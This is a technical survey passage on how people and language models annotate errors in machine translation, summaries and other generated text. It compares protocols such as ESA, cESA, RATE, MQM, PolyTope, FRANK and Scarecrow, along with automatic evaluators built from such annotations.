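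The number of translations on the screen also affected the scores. All ten translations averaged 1.6 to 6.5 points higher when raters saw three at a time. The human translation rose from 75.5 to 81.3 and moved from fifth place to third. cESA scores are therefore not quite comparable between campaigns that show different numbers of translations, even though the scale has the same descriptions.

Within a campaign, a translation could lose points just because it appears beside a better one. Zouhar and colleagues estimated this loss at about half a point on average and found that a translation's position on the screen had almost no effect. The loss is small compared with most gaps between systems, but the top two systems were only 0.6 points apart when three translations were shown together. Choosing at random which translations appear together spreads the loss fairly evenly across systems.

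### Starting from someone else's marks

Re-annotation lets raters find errors missed in the first pass. Riley had raters review error marks from humans and from two programs, one based on GPT-4 and the other on Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro.

Raters kept just under half of the programs' marks unchanged, changed about a quarter and deleted the rest. For every 100 marks they started with, they added 174 for Chinese to English and 202 for English to German. People working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the programs did. Because the programs missed so much, raters saved only 12% of their time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

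The marks did improve, however. Riley used human marks that a second person had reviewed as a stand-in for the correct answers. Raters who worked from scratch matched these with a character F1 of 0.33 for Chinese to English and 0.37 for English to German, while raters who started from a program's marks reached 0.38 and 0.43. This improvement takes no extra human time, whereas having a second person review human marks adds another round of work. That round is easier to justify for a test set that people will use for years than for a single ranking.

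Raters may trust whatever marks they are shown, even wrong ones. Riley tested this by planting false errors, each covering one or two words that none of the three earlier raters had marked, with a random category and major severity. Riley placed them among the marks of the rater who had marked the most errors, so that they would stand out less. The typical rater left only 9% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German, though the averages were higher because a few raters accepted many of them.

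This test probably underestimates the risk, because a random label on a random word is easy to reject, while a program's mistakes are often plausible. A program might mark an unusual but correct translation as "awkward", and a tired rater could easily let that stand. The test also provides little evidence about the errors a program misses, which a rater may be less likely to look for in a passage that looks already checked.

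Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan introduced a machine-assisted version of ESA in 2025. A program marks possible errors, and the rater corrects the marks before scoring the translation. Popov and colleagues credit this approach with cutting costs while maintaining quality. The risk of bias is similar to that in Riley's experiment, but it also affects the score, because raters use the marks as a guide when scoring. If the program marks three harmless phrases as errors, those marks could lower the score even if the rater deletes one of them.

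Machine-assisted marks can also bias tests of automatic evaluators. The program that supplied the marks, or a closely related one, may look more accurate than it is because raters left some of them in place. Annotating from scratch avoids this problem.

### Finer judgements for near-human translations

ESA and cESA simplify the rater's job, while Popov and colleagues argue that good translations need more careful judgement. They object to MQM's jump between minor and major errors, its long lists of overlapping categories, and its scores, which mostly reflect accuracy. They also think raters who spend less than a minute on a segment will miss subtle errors.

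The Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation (RATE) protocol keeps ten categories and an "other" option. Four cover meaning (mistranslation, undertranslation, overtranslation and omission) and six cover form, such as grammar, fluency and inconsistency. A wrong term counts as a mistranslation, which removes one of MQM's common borderline cases. Raters grade the severity of each error from 1 to 5, then score the segment's accuracy and fluency separately, out of 100. The RATE score is the sum of the severity grades, so lower is better.

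Thirteen translators tested RATE on 497 English segments from WMT 2024, judging one human and seven machine translations of each into Russian. Five of the eight translations are enough to show why the researchers wanted separate scores.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | RATE score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 12.6 |
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 12.2 |
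| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 15.9 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | 14.0 |

The human translation was third for accuracy and first for fluency. Its total RATE score did not differ significantly from those of Dubformer and Claude, so a user choosing by that score would miss a clear difference in fluency. GPT-4 was more accurate than Yandex's system but much less fluent. These results come from one human translation in one language pair, so they don't show that programs are generally more accurate than people.

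RATE's more detailed results may be due more to its raters than to its rules. Popov and colleagues had a separate group of native speakers judge the same translations with ESA. These raters didn't need a translation degree, but their English skills were verified and their guidelines included examples of English-to-Russian errors.

| | WMT's ESA raters | Popov and colleagues' ESA raters | RATE translators |
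|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Share of RATE's errors found | 21% | 52% | — |

The new ESA group used the same protocol as WMT's raters but marked five times as many errors, so choosing raters carefully and giving them time made a large difference. The researchers say that the choice of raters may matter more than the method. They couldn't afford to have the same people use both methods, so it remains unclear how much RATE adds.

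Marking more errors doesn't necessarily make an annotation better, either. The RATE translators found only 65% of the errors that the ESA group had marked, so they either missed some real errors or disagreed about what counts as one. They also took more than twice as long and were paid twice as much per hour, so a RATE segment cost about five times as much as one from the new ESA group. This makes RATE easier to justify for a few excellent systems than for a campaign with dozens.

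### WMT's move from MQM to contrastive ESA

WMT has long collected human judgements to rank translation systems and, in some years, a separate set to test automatic metrics. In 2021 it adopted MQM for testing metrics but kept cheaper scores for most system rankings. In 2022 it added descriptions to the 0 to 100 scale used for rankings, in the style of Google's Scalar Quality Metric, and by 2024 it was using ESA.

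In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation and MQM for only two, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, according to Kocmi and colleagues' findings for that year. The ESA pairs included English to Maasai and English to Bhojpuri, where experienced MQM raters would be hard to find. ESA let WMT use one method for many more languages, but it provided detailed error types for almost none of them.

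WMT switched to cESA for 2026 and also scores its automatic evaluators against the cESA judgements (WMT, 2026). The evaluators have to predict error spans and their severities, but not error categories. If raters notice an error but don't mark it, as often happened with the damaged words in Kocmi and colleagues' test, an evaluator that finds the error can now be penalised for it.

The organisers also changed which systems people judge. In earlier years they used automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. The 2025 results showed that this was risky, because Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human raters. For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones, and to show them weaker systems less often as results came in.

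WMT runs this evaluation with Pearmut, free software that Zouhar and Kocmi introduced in *Pearmut* (2026) to make human evaluation easier to set up. They found that 55 of 82 papers on translation models at major 2025 conferences reported no human evaluation. Pearmut supports MQM, Direct Assessment, ESA and its machine-assisted version, and can show several translations together. Five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a small evaluation in Pearmut, compared with 19 to 25 minutes in four other tools. Ten raters worked slightly faster in Pearmut than in WMT's older software, Appraise, though the difference could be due to chance.

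Pearmut can use the scores so far to choose which systems to show next. After every system has had a few judgements, one setting picks each system with probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank, so the leader is ten times as likely to appear as the system in tenth place. More of the judgements then go towards finding the best systems. A good system that scores badly at first by chance still gets some judgements, so its rank can improve.

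The disadvantage is that systems are no longer evaluated on the same texts. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that ordinary significance tests aren't strictly valid for data collected this way, and recommend corrections. Kanojia and colleagues note that WMT's 2026 raters judged different texts for different systems. This brings back a problem that probably distorted the German ranking in 2020.

Adaptive selection may also interfere with cESA's protection against scores being skewed by the other systems on the screen. Pearmut can show systems of similar quality together, which helps to tell the best ones apart. But strong systems then appear beside other strong systems more often, and each may score a fraction of a point lower as a result. Zouhar and colleagues measured a small effect with randomly chosen neighbours, so their result doesn't show how large the effect is when the software matches systems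 by quality.

### What categories are worth

Kocmi and colleagues defend dropping error categories because ESA is meant to evaluate systems, not diagnose their errors. Ranking systems only requires knowing which is better, and their ESA ranking matched WMT's as closely as the ranking from a new round of MQM did. Raters also don't have to learn a list of error types or decide whether a wrong technical word is a mistranslation or a terminology error. For a language with few available raters, the realistic alternative to ESA may be a score with no marked errors.

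Inconsistent labels are a weaker reason to drop categories. When Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters repeated their work after two months, only 29% of errors had overlapping marks. The broad category also matched for 19% of errors, and the severity for 17%. Severity, which ESA keeps, was no more consistent than category, even though raters had far fewer severities to choose from.

Developers lose more from ESA's lack of error categories. Suppose two systems each make 200 minor errors on a test set. If most of the first system's errors are quotation marks in the wrong style, a short program can fix them, but if most of the second's are awkward sentences, the developer may have to retrain it. ESA shows where all 400 errors are, but someone has to read them to discover this difference.

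WMT's 2026 test makes this loss more noticeable. Each text came with instructions, such as using a formal style or following a glossary, and ignoring them counts as an error. A major error marked on the informal German *du* could mean that the system did not follow an instruction to use formal language. Without error categories, nobody can count the errors that come from ignoring instructions separately from those that come from mistranslating the source.

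Users also can't reweight the errors by category for a new purpose. With MQM marks, a publisher can give fluency more weight, and a user of software manuals can ignore style. With ESA marks, users can change only the penalties for major and minor errors. They can't reproduce Google's standard score exactly, because it depends on knowing which minor errors are punctuation errors. This may be one reason adding up ESA marks matched WMT's MQM ranking less well than the raters' own scores did.

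Kocmi and colleagues point out that people can classify the marked errors later if they need to. This makes sense when a developer wants to study one system, because it avoids paying to classify errors in all the others. But whoever adds the categories has to check the source again and may not know why the rater marked a phrase. If a rater had only highlighted *Es* in Lommel and colleagues' Spanish example, that person would have to guess which of the three possible problems the rater saw.

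## Error categories for summaries and other generated text

A translation should contain everything in its source and nothing else, so a rater can check it phrase by phrase. Most other generated text corresponds less closely to its input. A three-sentence summary has to leave out most of the article. A program that writes a match report from a table of statistics has to choose which numbers to mention, and it may add true facts that the table doesn't contain. When a program continues a news story from its first sentence, the rater has almost no input to check the text against.

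Omissions are the clearest example. Translation raters can highlight the missing words in the source, as in Thellmann and colleagues' study, but a rater who did this for a summary would highlight nearly the whole article. In grammar correction, a rater can mark where a word is missing with a zero-length span, as Štulc and Drchal describe in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026). But a point missing from a summary often doesn't belong at any particular position.

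In 2020 and 2021, four research groups published error categories for summaries and other generated text. The programs they tested are long out of date, but later studies still use some of their categories.

### Choosing what to leave out

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) adapted MQM into PolyTope, a scheme of eight error types for summaries, in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* They redefined some of MQM's terms. In MQM, an addition is something the source doesn't contain, but in PolyTope it is an irrelevant detail that the summary takes from the article. An omission in PolyTope is a missing key point.

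PolyTope divides false statements into two types. An intrinsic inaccuracy misuses information from the article, for example by giving the distance to one building as the distance to another. An extrinsic inaccuracy brings in information from outside the article. The remaining error types are reversed meaning ("don't push a button" instead of "push a button"), duplication, word form and word order.

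Raters label each error's type and the part of the sentence it affects, such as the subject or a number, and a fixed table converts these two labels into a severity of minor, major or critical. A wrong number is always critical and a wrong preposition is always minor. This prevents arguments about severity, but it also means that a wrong age counts as much as a wrong dose. The score starts at 100 and falls with the penalties per word, with minor, major and critical errors weighted in the ratio 1 to 5 to 10.

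Three raters with a background in linguistics annotated ten systems' summaries of 150 news articles. Their scores on 20 documents had a correlation of 0.86. Additions and omissions made up 84% of the 4,946 errors, and there were no word order errors. Systems that copied whole sentences from the article never misstated a fact, but they often copied the wrong sentences. They generally beat systems that wrote their own sentences. The exception was BART, which had extensive prior training on general text and came first with a score of 89.4. Using the first three sentences of each article as the summary scored 82.0 and came fourth.

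The human-written summaries scored 96.4. One of their errors was saying "on Wednesday" where the article said "on April 1". An extrinsic inaccuracy is defined as a detail that is both false and absent from the article. This detail may have been true, so the raters seem to have been stricter than the definition.

### Checking each sentence against the article

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, looked only at whether each sentence of a summary agrees with the source article, not at which content the summary includes. They based their seven error types on linguistic theories of how sentences describe events. Their examples come from a text about the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

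| FRANK error type | Example or definition |
|---|---|
| Predicate | The regulator "rejected" the vaccine |
| Entity | The regulator approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing |
| Discourse link | Human trials come before the sequencing of the virus's DNA, when the article has the opposite order |
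| Out of article | China has started clinical trials, which the article doesn't mention |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too ungrammatical to mean anything |

Three crowd workers who had passed a test judged each of 4,942 sentences. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual, but only 0.39 on the type of error in sentences that all three rejected. Agreement between their majority verdicts and an expert's was higher, at 0.86 on 201 items. Pagnoni and colleagues had also asked workers to rate whole summaries on a scale, but agreement was lower.

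Errors appeared in 43% of summaries from a dataset whose summaries average three sentences, and in 92% of those from a dataset of one-sentence summaries. The errors in the one-sentence summaries were mostly information from outside the article or references to the wrong people or things.

Later researchers adjusted the list to suit their texts. *FRSUM* (2022) merged coreference, link and grammatical errors into "other" because they seldom appeared. TofuEval, another collection of annotated summaries, has error types for stating an opinion as fact and for changing tense or modality, according to *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024). Changing "may close" to "will close" in a summary is a circumstance error in FRANK, like a wrong date.

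### True in the data or true in the world

A text can also be true without being faithful to its input. Suppose a program writes that the Phoenix Suns' next basketball game is away to the Boston Celtics, although it has no data about future games. The statement is unsupported but could be true by luck. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) tell raters to mark such a statement only if it is false. They argue that users care about whether statements are true, and that people who know the sport can check facts without searching the program's data. A developer may reasonably prefer to mark unsupported statements even when they are true, since a program that produces them will probably get some wrong later.

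Thomson and Reiter's categories are wrong number, wrong name, wrong word, context error, not checkable and other. A context error misleads because of the surrounding text. For instance, a report says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15, but Thomas played for the other team. They tried categories that were more linguistic, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some raters struggled to understand them.

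A false sentence can have several corrections. If a report gives Lou Williams Solomon Hill's points and rebounds, a rater could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Raters should choose the correction with the fewest errors, so they mark the name. This rule doesn't help with "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" if Embiid led a different team, because changing either the player or the team makes the sentence true.

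Three crowd workers who followed basketball marked 21 computer-written reports and found 418 errors, about 20 per report. After the researchers corrected marks that broke the guidelines, chance-corrected agreement on the error type was 0.79. All three workers chose the same type for only 237 of the errors. When one worker disagreed, that worker had usually marked nothing, and the researchers thought most of these cases were oversights. Annotating each report cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time. The organisers of a 2021 competition, described in *Generation Challenges* (2021), therefore invited other teams to develop new ways to find such errors.

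### Text with only a prompt

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave language models the first sentence of a news article and had them write the next paragraph. Raters then marked problems with a scheme called Scarecrow, which has ten categories in three groups:

- Language errors: grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction and incoherent.
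- Factual errors: bad math, encyclopedic ("Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau") and commonsense (a spa that stitches dresses).
- Reader issues: technical jargon and "needs Google", for claims the rater would have to look up.

Reader issues aren't necessarily errors. Raters were told not to look up the claims they marked "needs Google", so this label records only that a reader can't judge a claim unaided.

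In pilot tests, most of the errors workers marked were real, but each worker missed many, so Dou and colleagues had ten trained crowd workers mark every paragraph. Krippendorff's alpha, computed word by word, was between 0.71 and 0.99 for the eight kinds of error. For encyclopedic errors, alpha was high (0.98) because the workers agreed about the vast majority of words, which contained no such error. Only 12% of the words that one worker marked as encyclopedic errors were also marked by another worker, compared with 61% for off-prompt text.

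GPT-3 made fewer encyclopedic and commonsense errors than the smaller models, but it was no better than some of them at staying on the prompt. The human-written paragraphs had the most reader issues, probably because real news contains many names and figures that readers can't confirm from memory.

### What carried over from MQM

| | MQM | PolyTope | FRANK | Thomson and Reiter | Scarecrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
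| Standard for content | Source and specifications | Article | Article | The real world | Prompt and the rater's own knowledge |
| What the rater labels | Spans | Spans | Sentences | Spans | Spans |
| Wrong content | Mistranslation and other accuracy types | Intrinsic inaccuracy, reversed meaning | Predicate, entity, circumstance | Number, name, word | Encyclopedic, commonsense, bad math |
| Content from outside the input | Addition | Extrinsic inaccuracy | Out of article | An error only if false or impossible to check | Often "needs Google" |
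| Missing content | Omission | Omission of a key point | — | — | — |
| Content the reader doesn't need | Audience appropriateness, in part | Addition | — | — | Off-prompt, in part |
| Links between statements | No dimension of its own | — | Coreference, discourse link | Context error | Self-contradiction, incoherent |
| Grammar | Linguistic conventions | Word form, word order | Only if it destroys the meaning | — | Grammar and usage |
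| Severity | Rater chooses | Fixed table | — | — | Rater chooses from three levels |

PolyTope and Scarecrow keep MQM's distinction between errors of content and errors of language, and every scheme has some category similar to mistranslation. MQM's categories for terminology, locale conventions and design have no real counterpart. The new categories mostly concern relevance, connections between sentences and whether a claim can be checked. A translator can usually take these from the source, but a program that writes its own text has to get them right itself.

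The agreement figures measure different things (agreement on scores, sentences, error types or individual words), and the raters had different amounts of help, so the figures don't show which scheme is most reliable.

### One summary, two diagnoses

The choice of scheme can change what a developer thinks is wrong with a program. Take this invented article:

> Mill Road bridge will close in March and reopen in August. Engineers have found cracks in its supports. Buses will take a ten-minute diversion. The bridge opened in 1931.

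A program summarises it as follows:

> Mill Road bridge, which opened in 1931, will close in August. Buses will take a ten-minute diversion.

| Problem | PolyTope | FRANK |
|---|---|---|
| "August" instead of "March" | Intrinsic inaccuracy in a time (critical) | Circumstance error |
| No mention of the cracks | Omission of a whole sentence (critical) | Not an error |
| "which opened in 1931" | Addition of a descriptive detail (major) | Not an error |
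| Result | 26 out of 100 | One of two sentences is factual |

Huang and colleagues' published scores are consistent with deducting 5 points for a critical error and 2.5 for a major one. On that basis, the summary loses 12.5 points over 17 words and scores 26. If the program corrects the month, the summary has no errors under FRANK, but its PolyTope score rises only to 56. A developer using FRANK would work on dates, and one using PolyTope would also work on content selection.

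Which diagnosis is better depends on who the summary is for. A bus passenger needs the month and the diversion but not the cracks, while a local historian might want the year. In MQM, the specifications would define the intended reader. Without them, PolyTope's raters have to decide for themselves what counts as a key point. FRANK does not assess whether a summary includes the key points.

### Newer schemes for data and medicine

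*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) drew on Thomson and Reiter's guidelines to categorize errors in texts about weather, phones and football. Its categories are contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. "Not checkable" now means that a rater can't verify the claim from the program's data, so the claim counts as an error even if it happens to be true. "Misleading" covers true statements that leave out something important, so raters can mark some omissions by highlighting the misleading words.

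The researchers compared language models with crowd workers. Of the 230 workers who took a test, only 50 passed. On these texts, the best models mostly agreed with a worker at least as well as two workers agreed with each other. Matching the workers' agreement is a low bar, though. In a sample of 108 marks made by workers, the researchers judged 45% fully correct, and another 17 marks identified a real problem but had the wrong category. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, in a sample that also included propaganda.

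Only about half of the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks, even when the category was ignored. A low match with human marks can therefore mean that the humans missed something. Marking 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, so a developer could afford expert checks on a sample of the model's marks. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the result may not hold for better human raters. In Almaghout and colleagues' translation data, newer models still matched WMT's raters less well than those raters matched one another.

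Annotating errors in medical text requires raters who can recognise clinical mistakes. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a hierarchy of error categories for replies that a language model drafts to patients' messages. It has five domains, 24 subdomains and 59 detailed codes. Its category for communication quality resembles MQM's style and audience dimensions, but its categories for clinical reasoning and privacy are not in MQM. Physicians wrote the first version, a model proposed more codes while labelling 1,000 drafts, and a physician revised the result.

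One physician then labelled 100 drafts and found errors in 57, nearly all of them involving clinical reasoning. The researchers had deliberately included a large share of drafts that a model had already flagged, so this isn't the overall error rate. Another model, given only the message, draft and patient's record, assigned the same domains as the physician for 45 drafts and the same detailed codes for 33. When it was also given up to five of the clinic's earlier replies as examples, it matched the physician's domains for 56 drafts and the detailed codes for 50. These counts include drafts in which both found no error. The earlier replies seem to have worked like specifications, showing the model how the clinic handles such requests. Because only one physician labelled the drafts, the study can't show whether two doctors would have agreed on the codes.

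Severity can be easier to define in medicine than in general text. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) classifies an AI system's wrong answers about cancer patients by whether relying on them would be expected to change how a clinician manages the patient. By this test, 33 of 469 answers (7.0%) had a clinically significant error. *MedErrBench* (2026) instead sorts errors into ten types and covers English, Chinese and Arabic. One such error is misreading a normal blood sugar result as diabetes.

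Even experts disagree when they label errors. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), physicians' labels overlapped by only 0.27 for the type of error and 0.35 for the clinical risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one patient history, three physicians each marked a different problem, and they may all have been right. The first marked a missing stomach operation, the second marked the account of the patient's visits to the doctor, and the third marked findings in the wrong place on the timeline.

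Annotators' agreement about correct text can hide their disagreement about errors. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked individual claims from model-written summaries against patients' records and agreed on 88.5% of them. But when at least one clinician thought the record didn't support a claim, they agreed only 34.0% of the time.

### Rubrics and preferences for open-ended text

Raters can check generated text against a patient's record, but an open-ended prompt often allows answers that have nothing in common. Dou and colleagues give the example of a blog title, "Recipes for success this Holiday season", which could reasonably be followed by instructions for roasting a turkey or advice on coping with travel. In their experiment, off-prompt was the most common error that raters marked in the human paragraphs, even though a journalist had written each one to follow the opening sentence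 used as its prompt. The researchers suspect that many of these marks were false alarms.

People can also agree on the flaws in a text but disagree on whether it is bad. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what makes a text "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI writing, and developed seven categories from the answers: density, relevance, factuality, bias, structure, coherence and tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each was slop, and marked the problems.

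Between 64% and 80% of one editor's marks overlapped with another's, but there was practically no chance-corrected agreement on whether a text was slop (−0.12 to 0.11). A coefficient less sensitive to how often editors say yes gave 0.07 to 0.21. The overlap figures aren't corrected for chance, so they exaggerate the contrast. Still, a formula that adds up the marks would hide the different importance editors gave them. The marks help explain a verdict, since editors' opinions of a text were related to problems such as poor coherence and relevance.

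In a pairwise comparison, people choose the text they prefer, so a funny or unusually clear text can win even if the other has no errors. With one setting, GPT-3 produced paragraphs with as few marked errors as the human-written ones, but that doesn't show that readers would find them equally interesting.

Dou and colleagues object that a preference between two texts doesn't show where either one fails. People can also prefer a text for the wrong reasons. Shaib and colleagues cite research by Bharadwaj and others on reward models, which are programs that learn to predict people's preferences. These models gave too much weight to superficial features, including length, jargon and flattery.

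A rubric is a list of requirements that a rater checks one by one. For the bridge summary, it could include "gives the correct closing month" and "explains why the bridge will close". The summary fails the second requirement because it omits the cracks, and the rater doesn't have to find a place to mark the omission. The rubric's author writes the specifications that open-ended tasks lack. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the summary also included a false claim that the bridge would charge a toll, it could still meet both requirements, whereas a rater looking for errors would probably notice the claim.

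Kasner and colleagues recommend combining error spans with other methods, because spans are poorly suited to omissions and overall style. For translation, *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) already uses rubrics specific to each case to help find MQM errors. For open-ended writing, the choice of method is still largely a matter of judgement, because none of these studies had the same raters use error marks, rubrics and preferences on the same texts. Error marks are easiest to defend for claims that someone can check. For relevance or tone, asking raters for a preference at least avoids treating their taste as a mistake by the writer.

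## Automatic evaluators built from error annotations

A developer who changes a translation program every week can't ask translators to mark thousands of segments after each change, so developers use automatic evaluators instead. They build many of these from earlier expert annotations, which can supply scores or error spans to predict, or instructions and examples for a language model.

| | Input | What the annotations supply | Output |
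|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, MetricX | A translation with its source, a reference or both | A score for each training segment | One number |
| xCOMET | The same | Scores, and error spans with severities | A number, and error spans with severities |
| GEMBA-MQM, AutoMQM, Error Analysis Prompting | The same, plus instructions and a few annotated examples | The instructions, the examples and the scoring formula, but no training | A list of errors, from which a formula computes the score |

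These designs date from 2024 or earlier. They are still in use, though the language models in the early experiments are long out of date.

### Learning the score

COMET and MetricX start from neural networks that have already learned from large amounts of text in many languages. Developers then train the network on translations that people have scored. The network predicts a number for each translation, and training adjusts the network to make the error smaller, typically measured as

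error = (predicted score − human score)².

Suppose a rater gave "I don't speak Spanish!" an MQM score of 10.1 and the program predicts 4.1. The squared error is 36, and training moves the program's predictions for this translation and similar ones closer to 10.1. The score indicates that the translation is bad, but not that "Spanish" is one of the reasons. A translation with two different major errors and a misplaced comma would have the same target score.

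Automatic evaluators can also be trained on scores other than MQM. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) report in *The Devil is in the Errors* that the two best evaluators at WMT 2022, COMET-22 and MetricX-XXL, were trained on Direct Assessment scores. In one experiment, they trained Google's PaLM-2 language model to sort translations into five quality classes, and training on MQM scores worked slightly better than training on Direct Assessment scores. They also note that most evaluators trained on MQM data use only the final score, not the error spans and categories.

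Training on scores helped most with judging individual segments. When Fernandes and colleagues prompted a version of PaLM-2 to score English-to-German translations without a reference, its scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human MQM scores. Training raised the correlation to 0.49. Smaller versions of the model were poor evaluators before training but nearly matched the larger ones after it.

### Learning the spans

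Training a program to locate errors requires a tag for each word. WMT has produced these tags from MQM annotations by marking every word inside an error span "bad" and every other word "OK". If a rater marks "I" and "Spanish" as errors in "I don't speak Spanish", the tags are bad, OK, OK, bad. The program learns to predict the tags, and each unbroken run of words it tags "bad" becomes a predicted error span.

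xCOMET, published in 2024, predicts a score and also marks spans as minor, major or critical. As Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) point out in *CompactQE*, it doesn't assign categories. A user can see that "Spanish" is a major error and will easily work out why. The reason is harder to guess when xCOMET marks a phrase that is grammatical but slightly awkward.

Errors that raters fail to mark are a particular problem for this kind of training. If a rater overlooks "Spanish", the word gets the tag "OK", and the program learns to classify the mistake as correct.

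xCOMET has also fallen behind newer language models as a source of scores. The AI company Cohere compared several evaluators with its own human judgements of 24,000 machine-translated segments in ten languages. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, report that the XL version of xCOMET agreed with people on 44.9% of comparisons between two translations of the same source. A version of BLEU managed 43.7%, and GPT-5.4 reached 50.6% when Cohere asked it to mark errors and give a score.

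### Giving a language model the rater's instructions

Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to mark errors as a human rater would, instead of training an evaluator. Error Analysis Prompting, AutoMQM and GEMBA-MQM all took this approach in 2023. In each, the model lists the errors, and a formula converts the list into a score.

The prompt that Lu and colleagues wrote for Error Analysis Prompting contains a worked example. A Chinese news report says that Beijing's market regulator inspected more than 2,000 businesses before the National Day holiday. In the translation, the regulator inspected "more than 2,000 households of various business subjects". The prompt gives the source, a reference, the translation and a request to identify the major and minor errors, followed by this answer:

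| Severity | Marked words | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Major | "BEIJING" | Omission (the news agency's name is missing) |
| Major | "subjects" | Mistranslation |
| Minor | "households of various" | Mistranslation |
| Minor | "festival" | Mistranslation |
| Minor | "supervision" | Mistranslation |
| Minor | The regulator's name | Inappropriate for context |
| Minor | "BEIJING" | Spelling |

The prompt then presents a new translation, and the model lists its errors in the same way. A second request asks only for the number of major and minor errors, which would be "2, 5" for the Beijing report. The score is

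score = −(weight of a major error × number of major errors) − number of minor errors.

With Google's weight of 5, the Beijing translation scores −(5 × 2) − 5 = −15. Lu and colleagues chose a separate weight for each model. With their weight of 6 for GPT-3.5, the score is −17, and with 10 for Llama 2, it is −25. Their results changed little among weights of at least 5, but accuracy dropped substantially with weights below 3, so the models' distinction between major and minor errors was useful.

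The prompt departs from Google's rules in two ways. It sets no limit on the number of errors, while Google's raters record at most five. A translation with two major and five minor errors would get 15 penalty points under the prompt but 13 from Google's raters, who would leave out two of the minor errors. The prompt also counts "purely subjective opinions about the translation" as minor errors, at one point each. Google's raters would mark them as neutral.

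Small changes in the procedure had large effects on the results from models of the time. When Lu and colleagues asked Llama 2 to list and count the errors in a single request, it ranked only 57% of system pairs in the same order as the human MQM scores. When they asked for the counts in a separate request, the figure rose to 85%. A simple program that counted the listed errors did almost as well, so the problem seems to have been the model's counting.

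AutoMQM, from Fernandes and colleagues, uses nearly the same instructions but also requires a category for each error. Ordinary code then adds up the penalties, with weights close to Google's. The prompt needs annotated examples, because without them the models' answers were uninformative or hard for software to read.

Examples in the prompt worked much better when the model was asked to list errors than when it was asked for a score. When Fernandes and colleagues asked PaLM-2 for a score from 0 to 100, it almost always gave one of a few numbers, such as 90 or 95. It never gave 79 until they included one example with that score, and then 79 became its most common answer. With AutoMQM, which asks the model to list errors, results improved with up to four examples and depended less on which ones the researchers chose.

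Listing errors also brought the larger PaLM-2 model's scores closer to human MQM scores. The correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.43 for English to German and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Chinese to English. The benefit for a smaller model was unclear. MetricX-XXL, which was trained on human scores, still had much higher correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. The larger PaLM-2 model found more than half of the words in major errors, but it marked about five words per error, while the human raters marked about two.

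GEMBA-MQM uses three fixed examples and no reference, so the same prompt works for any pair of languages. A later version runs the prompt ten times and averages the scores. This makes the result more reliable, but scoring each segment costs about ten times as much.

### Removing doubtful marks

Language models often mark things that aren't errors. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, test each mark by trying to correct it. The letters APE stand for automatic post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation with software. The same language model does all three steps:

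1. It lists the errors in a translation, using the GEMBA-MQM prompt.
2. It corrects the translation once for each error, changing "Jerry went to the bookstore" to "Mike went to the bookstore", for example, if the source names Mike.
3. It compares each corrected version with the original. If the correction isn't an improvement, the error is dropped from the list.

The score is then computed from the errors that remain. In tests with eight open models on translations from WMT 2022, agreement with human judgements of individual segments rose for every model, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Dropping errors at random made agreement worse, so the improvement didn't come just from having fewer errors. Most of the errors the method dropped were minor.

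The remaining marks still matched human ones poorly. For the larger Llama 3 model, the share of marked words that human raters had also marked rose from 16.2% to 17.2%. A model that wrongly marks a phrase as an error may also choose its own unnecessary correction over the original, so the false mark remains. The method also can't recover errors that the model missed in the first step. The two extra steps generate more than twice as much text as the first.

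Guttmann and colleagues wanted a method for companies that can't send confidential texts to an outside provider, so they used open models small enough to run on the company's own computers. They asked each model for the errors, a correction for each error, a fully corrected translation and a score from 0 to 100, all at once. Dropping errors whose suggested correction didn't appear in the model's corrected translation hardly helped.

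Simpler checks removed far more errors. The researchers deleted marks on phrases that weren't in the translation and kept only one copy of any error that a model had listed under several severities. For Czech to German, this removed half of the 44,099 errors that a version of Qwen3 had marked, but only 7% of those marked by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Without such checks, a company could penalise a translation for words it doesn't contain.

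### Choosing categories for each translation

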